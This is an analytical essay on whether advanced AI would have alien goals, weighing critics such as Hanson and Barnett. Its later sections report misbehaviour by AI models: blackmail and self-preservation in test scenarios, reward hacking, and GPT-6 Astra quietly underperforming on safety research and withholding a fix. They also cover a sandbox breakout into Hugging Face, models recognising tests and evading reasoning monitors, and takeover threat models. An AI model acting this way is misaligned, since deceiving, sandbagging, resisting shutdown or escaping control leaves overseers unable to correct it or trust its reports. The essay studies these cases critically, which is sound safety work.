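In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Robin Hanson objects that the book's argument would also apply to human descendants whose values change. He summarises the argument roughly as three claims: knowing how a mind evolved or was trained tells you little about what it will want later, most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us, and few minds are happy or contain anything else of value. He replies that if we divide our descendants into a small "us" and a large "them", we can't predict what "they" will want, and they will be stronger than we are. The same reasoning then implies that they will kill us and that we ought to prevent them from existing.

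Some people have replied to Hanson that AI will change faster than our descendants will. He thinks cultural change is also fast, and sees no reason to care about clock time rather than how much happens. Others have said human desires are harder to reshape than an AI's, but he thinks culture reshapes them a great deal.

A better reply from defenders is that our descendants will begin as children with brains much like ours, raised by people who love them. A defender wrote under the review that fun survives because creatures who enjoy it choose to make others who will. Similarly, an engineer could change an engine's blueprint without ruining the engine, though random changes would ruin it. Hanson answered that the book doesn't discuss such well-informed changes, and asked whether they are really more feasible for human descendants than for AI. The question is fair, since nobody engineers most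 cultural change either.

Another commenter thought Hanson had read the book unfairly, because Yudkowsky and Soares say only that the details of an AI's desires are unpredictable. Hanson replied that if developers could predict the broad features, they could make AIs whose broad features people liked. This is his best point. Defenders can answer it only by arguing that broadly good values aren't good enough, so their case depends on value being fragile.

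Carlsmith applies the same test to people alive now. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with perfect experiences inside a machine. By Yudkowsky's standards, their ideal futures would be nearly worthless. People's values also differ because people tend to favour themselves. The general argument for fragility sets no limit on how small a difference can be disastrous. Defenders who would trust other people with the future but distrust every AI need some reason to think that humans are similar enough, or would come to agree after enough reflection.

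Carlsmith himself thinks that many people, if given complete control, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. If he is right, at least some differences in values are survivable. He suspects that much of the problem comes from imagining any single agent with that much control. People with different values can live together partly because none can dictate to the rest. But he warns that having many AIs is not enough. A world of competing staple-maximisers and thumbtack-maximisers would be little better than one full of paperclips, so people would still need some power of their own, or powerful friends.

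The fragility of value could also make an AI more dangerous before it has taken power. If small differences in values ruin a future, a future that people control would look almost worthless to an AI with values slightly different from ours. It would have little to lose, so it would accept a much riskier bid for power.

Hanson has accused people who worry about AI of treating it as an outsider whose values don't count. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that they do care about other minds, and would consider it a tragedy if AIs failed to fulfil those broader values. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky welcomed a future of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, but denied that it would come about unless someone wanted it. Hanson thinks joy is probably common among minds, while Yudkowsky and Soares think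 it is rare. Neither side has much evidence, since the only minds anyone has studied closely for signs of joy evolved on Earth.

### Would an AI leave people alone?

The future could lose most of its potential value even if AIs killed no one. *Being nicer than Clippy*, another of Carlsmith's essays, separates the question of whether AIs would kill everyone from that of what they would do with spare matter and energy. An AI might fill distant galaxies with something dull and leave the Earth alone. It would give up very little by sparing the Earth, which receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

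Defenders reply that a vastly stronger AI with no concern for people would have no reason to give up even a little to spare them. It might be able to stop people from building a rival by watching them instead of killing them, but Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that taking people apart sounds much easier than watching them closely enough.

Being useful to an AI might keep people alive, but only if the AI couldn't gain more by replacing them. Economists use the idea of comparative advantage to explain why even someone who is worse at everything can be worth trading with. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him and operating instead. But this assumes that the secretary will be there anyway. If she could turn the resources he uses into a machine that typed better than he did, she would gain more by replacing him. An AI that could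 easily rearrange matter would have that option, unless people could make it lose more than it gained by trying.

Some people hope that an AI would keep them as pets. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, on the book's website, answers that the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. It adds that many of the remaining horses are alive because people love them, and that there would be even fewer if there were an artificial horse that was cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride.

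An AI could also value something that people provide without caring about them. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI, thought that an AI with a taste for simplicity would love humans because they are so good at simplifying things. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against this kind of hope using an imaginary AI that loves symmetry. People are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could arrange their atoms more symmetrically. Even if it had an odd notion of symmetry that only humans could satisfy, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using few resources. Similarly, farmers who wanted eggs bred chickens to lay faster and packed them into cages rather than giving them pleasant lives. The argument also applies to plans to make an AI that values truth or beauty above all else.

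An AI might still care about people themselves, at least a little. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. They are right, since an employee who steals only when nobody is watching may look honest nearly all the time. Soares also claims that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

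The further claim is much less convincing. The AI would have to care about what people want for themselves, and not about some symmetrical or egg-laying version of them. But it wouldn't have to care very much, and most of its other goals could be badly wrong. If saving humanity takes a billionth of its resources, a very weak concern for people could be enough, as long as none of its stronger desires gave it a reason to harm them. An AI like that might waste nearly everything people could have done with the universe, and Yudkowsky would still call the result a catastrophe, but building it would not have killed everyone.

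## What does the behaviour of current AI systems show?

Today's chatbots usually act as if they cared about people, but they sometimes behave very badly. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this misbehaviour as a sign of strange underlying drives. Their critics reply that it looks like human misbehaviour.

An AI might behave badly because it wants something no person would want, as Mink wanted strings of nonsense text, because it is acting like the people and fictional characters in the writing it learned from, or because its training rewarded the bad behaviour. Only a motive like Mink's would be direct evidence of alien goals, though an AI with human-like or reward-seeking motives could also be dangerous.

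### Six kinds of episode

In the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of episode that they think look just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues quote the list to reject it. The table compares each item with a human parallel and addresses whether training could have rewarded it.

| Episode | Human parallel | Could training have rewarded it? |
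|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed, wrote self-copying malicious programs and left itself messages | An employee fighting dismissal | Probably not directly |
| Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a scenario Anthropic made up | Killing to survive | Probably not directly |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks | A student copying answers | Yes, if cheating passed the tests |
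| Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" | Antisemites | Unclear |
| ChatGPT flattered users extravagantly after an update | Flatterers | Yes, because people rate flattery highly |
| Chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide | A friend who agrees with everything | Partly, for the same reason |

Barnett and colleagues argue that every item fits a "human drives" theory better, and they point out that Hitler was a real person. Collier made the same objection about Sydney, the Bing persona that behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend.

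The behaviour does look human, as the critics say, but any system trained to continue human text will look human, whatever is going on inside it. An actor who plays a jealous lover need not be jealous. Yudkowsky and Soares use this point to dismiss friendly behaviour, since developers train chatbots repeatedly until they act friendly. But a chatbot's antisemitism might be an act too, so Yudkowsky and Soares can't treat unfriendly behaviour as clear evidence of what is underneath.

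Barnett and colleagues go further and argue that human-like AI should be acceptable. They reason that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, so they should presumably also accept a superintelligence that is morally similar to humans. But "human-like" covers Hitler as well as the average person, and few people would want either to have unlimited power. Barnett and colleagues add that this sort of behaviour is as rare among chatbots as it is among people. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because an antisemite is a separate person from other people, while the same weights produce all of a chatbot's conversations, good and bad.

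### Knowing what people want

Thorstad put Stuart Russell's tumour scenario to GPT-4o. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible research strategies. He then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up its research, and it refused.

Thorstad also asked GPT-4o about a case from the research literature. A simple game-playing agent had learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. GPT-4o rejected this strategy as inefficient because the game gives points for chests. Thorstad concludes that goals will misgeneralise less as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He adds that no known example comes close to the kind of error that would lead an AI to disempower humanity.

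The refusal makes Russell's particular route to disaster look less likely, because a language model can fill in what a careless instruction leaves out. But nobody offered GPT-4o a higher score for spreading tumours, and companies train their models to refuse requests like this one. The test shows what GPT-4o says when asked, but not what it would do if harming people helped it complete a task.

An AI model can know what users want and still act against it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task's set-up. METR, which tests AI systems independently, ruled out misunderstanding as the explanation. The models showed that they knew users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked, but cheated anyway.

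Thorstad can still reply that cheating on a programming test is far less serious than giving people cancer. Many people who exaggerate their expenses would never hurt anyone. METR's finding undermines his method, which was to ask the model, more than it undermines his doubts about how bad misaligned goals would be.

### Where the blackmail came from

Researchers have studied blackmail more closely than most of the other behaviour on the list. In one test, an AI with access to email learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that Kyle is having an affair. Models that blackmailed him often gave a reason. One reasoned that its primary goal was to serve American interests and that it couldn't do so after being decommissioned. This is a small-scale example of the instrumental convergence thesis, and defenders of the argument can fairly cite it in support of step 5. But the researchers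 had given the model its goal, and patriotism is a familiar human motive.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. They concluded that safety training had left a gap, not that training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour. Nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the test gave the model a job and tools. They think the model treated this unfamiliar prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act, based on the large amount of science fiction in its training data. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

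If stories caused the misbehaviour, training on better ones should reduce it. The researchers trained on about 14 million tokens of model-written fiction in which AIs behave well. The stories weren't aimed at blackmail, but misbehaviour fell significantly. Training on a larger set of stories, mixed with documents about Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should think and behave), cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

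They also gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of example conversation and measured how often it then committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons well about ethics | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of this material | about 1% |
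| A much smaller set of chats advising people about *their* ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Training the AI on examples of resisting temptation barely helped unless the examples included good reasons for resisting. Training it on chats in which it gave advice worked as well as the best of the other training sets, with about a twenty-eighth of the text, although the AI in those chats faced no dilemma itself and had no tools. These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes that training can instil a general concern with doing right.

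The motive looks indirectly human-like, because people wrote stories about machines that turn on their makers and the model apparently copied those machines. If it had blackmailed Kyle because of some deep and inhuman drive, it's hard to see why reading about kind AIs would have made much difference. Defenders could answer that the stories changed only how the model acts in tests of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues checked for that problem and found it when they trained the model directly on situations like those in the test. That training improved its test scores but not its results in broader audits of its behaviour. Training on the advice chats improved both.

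Some of their results are less reassuring. After this training, a model still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think", so it had not fully taken on the character they were teaching. They do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they have no systematic evidence about how the methods work on larger models.

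Alignment training sometimes carries over to new situations and sometimes doesn't, and researchers can't yet tell in advance which will happen. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, worries in *An Alien Mind* that a model which thinks generally "aligned" thoughts may learn to bend them if its developers train it hard enough on very difficult objectives. He calls machine intelligence alien because it comes from a different process than ours, and we therefore can't assume that it will apply human principles to new situations as a person would. He does not predict alien goals of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

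### When narrow training spreads

In 2025 Owain Evans and other researchers trained a language model on computer code with hidden security flaws. BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen* reports that models trained in this narrow way praised dictators and gave malicious advice. Evans calls this emergent misalignment.

This is good evidence for part of step 4, because few people would have expected training on insecure code to make a model express admiration for dictators. But in human writing, people who secretly sabotage others' work also tend to be unpleasant in other ways, and the model seems to have learned these traits together. There would be no reason for an AI whose values had no connection to ours to associate insecure code with tyranny.

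The effects of training meant to improve a model can also spread in unwanted ways. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to have a particular character by following a set of rules. They made several versions and checked each for emergent misalignment. None was egregiously misaligned, but a subtler kind of misalignment became much more common.

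| Version | Subtly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1.0% |
| Trained on assigned rules | 15.0% |
| Trained on bare rules | 32.5% |
| Trained on rules grounded in values | 40.5% |

The "subtle" category includes answers that were merely politically sensitive, so the numbers probably make the problem look worse than it is. But some of the behaviour was plainly bad, as when two of the trained versions forwarded confidential documents to an outside address in a test like the one with Kyle, which the original model declined to do. The version trained on rules grounded in values did worst on the subtle measure, so giving a model reasons as well as rules doesn't always help as much as it helped Claude.

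### The model that quietly did less

In August 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was oddly unhelpful with research on AI safety. It abandoned solutions that worked, demanded unnecessary preparations and reported obstacles that didn't exist. A project to measure sabotage by AI made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

In November, OpenAI published an investigation that Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers built pairs of coding tasks and scored the work against a hidden checklist. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the code in each pair was technically the same. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, presenting it as either safety research or research on making AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of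 the checklist in the safety version and 16% in the version about making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both.

The researchers then left out certain runs to see what was behind the gap.

| Runs left out | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Runs in which Astra openly refused | 5 |
| Also runs whose written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help secretly | 4.7 |
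| Also runs whose reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap came from runs in which Astra had some ethical doubt but neither refused nor stated a decision to hold back. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half. In one case from OpenAI's research, a colleague wanted to train a model to evade monitoring. Astra found a fix that would have let the experiment continue, but withheld it without telling anyone.

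An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thinks the model is simply uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to break their own rules. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, suspects that safety research resembles the requests models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to trigger an open refusal. Neel Nanda, another safety researcher, replied that an aligned model would just tell the user it didn't want to help. Soares thinks a surprise like this shows that the developers have no idea what is going on inside the model and should stop.

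Having scruples about a distasteful assignment is very human, and so is quietly holding back effort instead of objecting. The rewards used in training may explain the secrecy. The gap was close to zero when reinforcement learning began and grew during training. In some tests, one of the automated graders used in that training scored quietly withholding help above both refusing and doing the job, though IT之家 reports that OpenAI could not establish that this grader was the cause. The company also found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research, but it couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in Astra's written reasoning.

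Soares is right that nobody predicted this behaviour. It is serious whatever the motive, because researchers might abandon a good idea after an AI had quietly botched it. But the behaviour looks like badly applied human values, and Soares would need other evidence to show that the values are alien.

### Cheating for a better score

Much of the other recent misbehaviour consists of cheating, or reward hacking. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, published the results of a test that gives AI agents opportunities to cheat in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

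The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, found much higher cheating rates with its own test, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives rates of 11% for Opus 5.5 (the most honest model in that ranking), 39% for the runner-up and 78% for Grok. The rates depend on what the testers count as cheating and how tempting they make it, but both tests found large differences between companies.

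Alien drives aren't needed to explain this cheating. A model that earns a reward for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work, as Gray Swan explains in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The companies all use gradient descent, so the differences between them also suggest that cheating isn't an unavoidable result of it. Better checks and training presumably account for some of the improvement.

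A low rate can still mean a lot of cheating. Gray Swan points out that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If an agent met 100 of them, and cheated independently at each with a probability of 0.8%, the chance that it would cheat at least once is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

At 4.1%, the chance would be about 98%.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible. He later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He gives his reasons in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026). If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at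 around 50%. He stressed that he has no quantitative model and that any such figure is a subjective opinion.

His argument starts with models that cheat. Companies reward models for high scores, and so produce models that pursue them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* describes the next stage, in which an AI begins to treat the rules and the people who enforce them as obstacles to its task.

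Christiano's main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment meant to keep them off the internet and got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the actions against Hugging Face. Christiano thinks the incident followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

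This route to disaster doesn't depend on most of the premises that critics of the alien-goals argument dispute, such as claims about evolution or about how many possible goals are bad. An AI that wanted only high scores would still have alien goals in one sense, because a number in a computer has little to do with anything people value. But its goal would not be mysterious. Yudkowsky and Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict", whereas Christiano predicts a specific one and explains where it comes from.

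A more specific forecast is also easier to test. If models want high scores, they should cheat when they can get away with it, and METR caught several doing so. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is some evidence that developers can reduce the problem. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The big gap in his case is the escalation from cheating on a task to overthrowing a government. The Hugging Face incident shows that some of the steps are possible, but it lacks the ones by which a cheating model would seize power.

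### Would good behaviour last?

Defenders of the argument for alien goals don't think even many more reassuring results would settle the matter, because engineers can only run their tests while AI is still too weak to defeat humans. Yudkowsky and Soares think it matters little how quickly AI gets past that stage. They compare AI to enslaved dragons that will one day turn on their owners together, whether they grew up fast or slowly.

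Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows how dragons would behave, because dragons don't exist. They expect a long middle period in which an AI would be like Microsoft, hard to switch off but unable to take over the world. They expect people to see problems and correct them, as OpenAI did from GPT-1 to GPT-5 without a grand solution to alignment.

Such corrections might miss what *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls "dangerous inputs", situations in which an AI that turned against people could really succeed. Developers can't safely test an AI on dangerous inputs, so they have to train and test it on safe ones and hope that its good behaviour carries over. The hard question is what an AI would do if nothing could stop it in the way that other companies, courts and armies could stop Microsoft's managers.

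The record so far partly supports both sides. Training on chats was enough while Claude mostly chatted, but it failed when Claude got tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model built to work for long periods behaved badly during limited use inside the company, in ways that no test before its release had caught. So good behaviour has failed to carry over more than once, across changes much smaller than the one Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. But OpenAI also paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This gives Barnett and colleagues a strong example of learning from mistakes, though it worked because the mistakes were small enough to survive.

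### Tests that the model recognises

Testing is also difficult because models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Transformer raised the concern that the model's awareness of being evaluated might lead it to behave well just to pass. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version, the one with the lowest cheating rate, shows even more signs of this awareness. That version is also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Gibbs's *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

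Suspecting a test is not the same as behaving differently because of it. An honest employee may guess that the new customer is an inspector and treat her exactly like everyone else. But suspicion makes a pass less informative. To take some invented numbers, suppose an AI with hidden bad goals suspects a test 96% of the time. It behaves well whenever it does, and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. It will pass a given test with a probability of

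0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98

An AI with good goals always passes, so one pass should raise someone's confidence that an AI's goals are good from 50% to only about 50.5%.

More tests help only if the AI's suspicions vary from one test to the next. If each of 100 tests independently had a 4% chance of seeming real, the AI with bad goals would pass them all only about 13% of the time, and a clean record would raise confidence to about 88%. But suspicion probably isn't independent, because a scenario that offers an AI a chance to seize power is much more likely to look staged than one about fixing a spreadsheet. If the AI recognises every test of that kind, even thousands of passes would be almost no evidence of what it would do with real power.

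Failures also become harder to interpret. If Claude 4 took the emails about Kyle for the start of a story, its blackmail may have been closer to role-play than to self-preservation. That would weaken the evidence for dangerous goals, though an AI that played the same role in a real office would do just as much harm.

Reading a model's reasoning can help, since an AI sometimes writes down that it suspects a test or has decided to cheat. OpenAI avoids training on this reasoning so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But Pachocki reports that the company can rely on it less and less, because newer models can do more without writing anything down and are better at manipulating their own reasoning.

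Evidence from ordinary use avoids some of these problems, because a model has less reason to suspect that a routine request is a test. OpenAI first learned of Astra's underperformance from employees doing their ordinary work. When the company searched its records, it found an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of requests about safety and alignment, compared with 0.11% of requests about capabilities. Records like these can show how a model behaves in everyday work, but a model rarely has a chance to take over the world in that setting.
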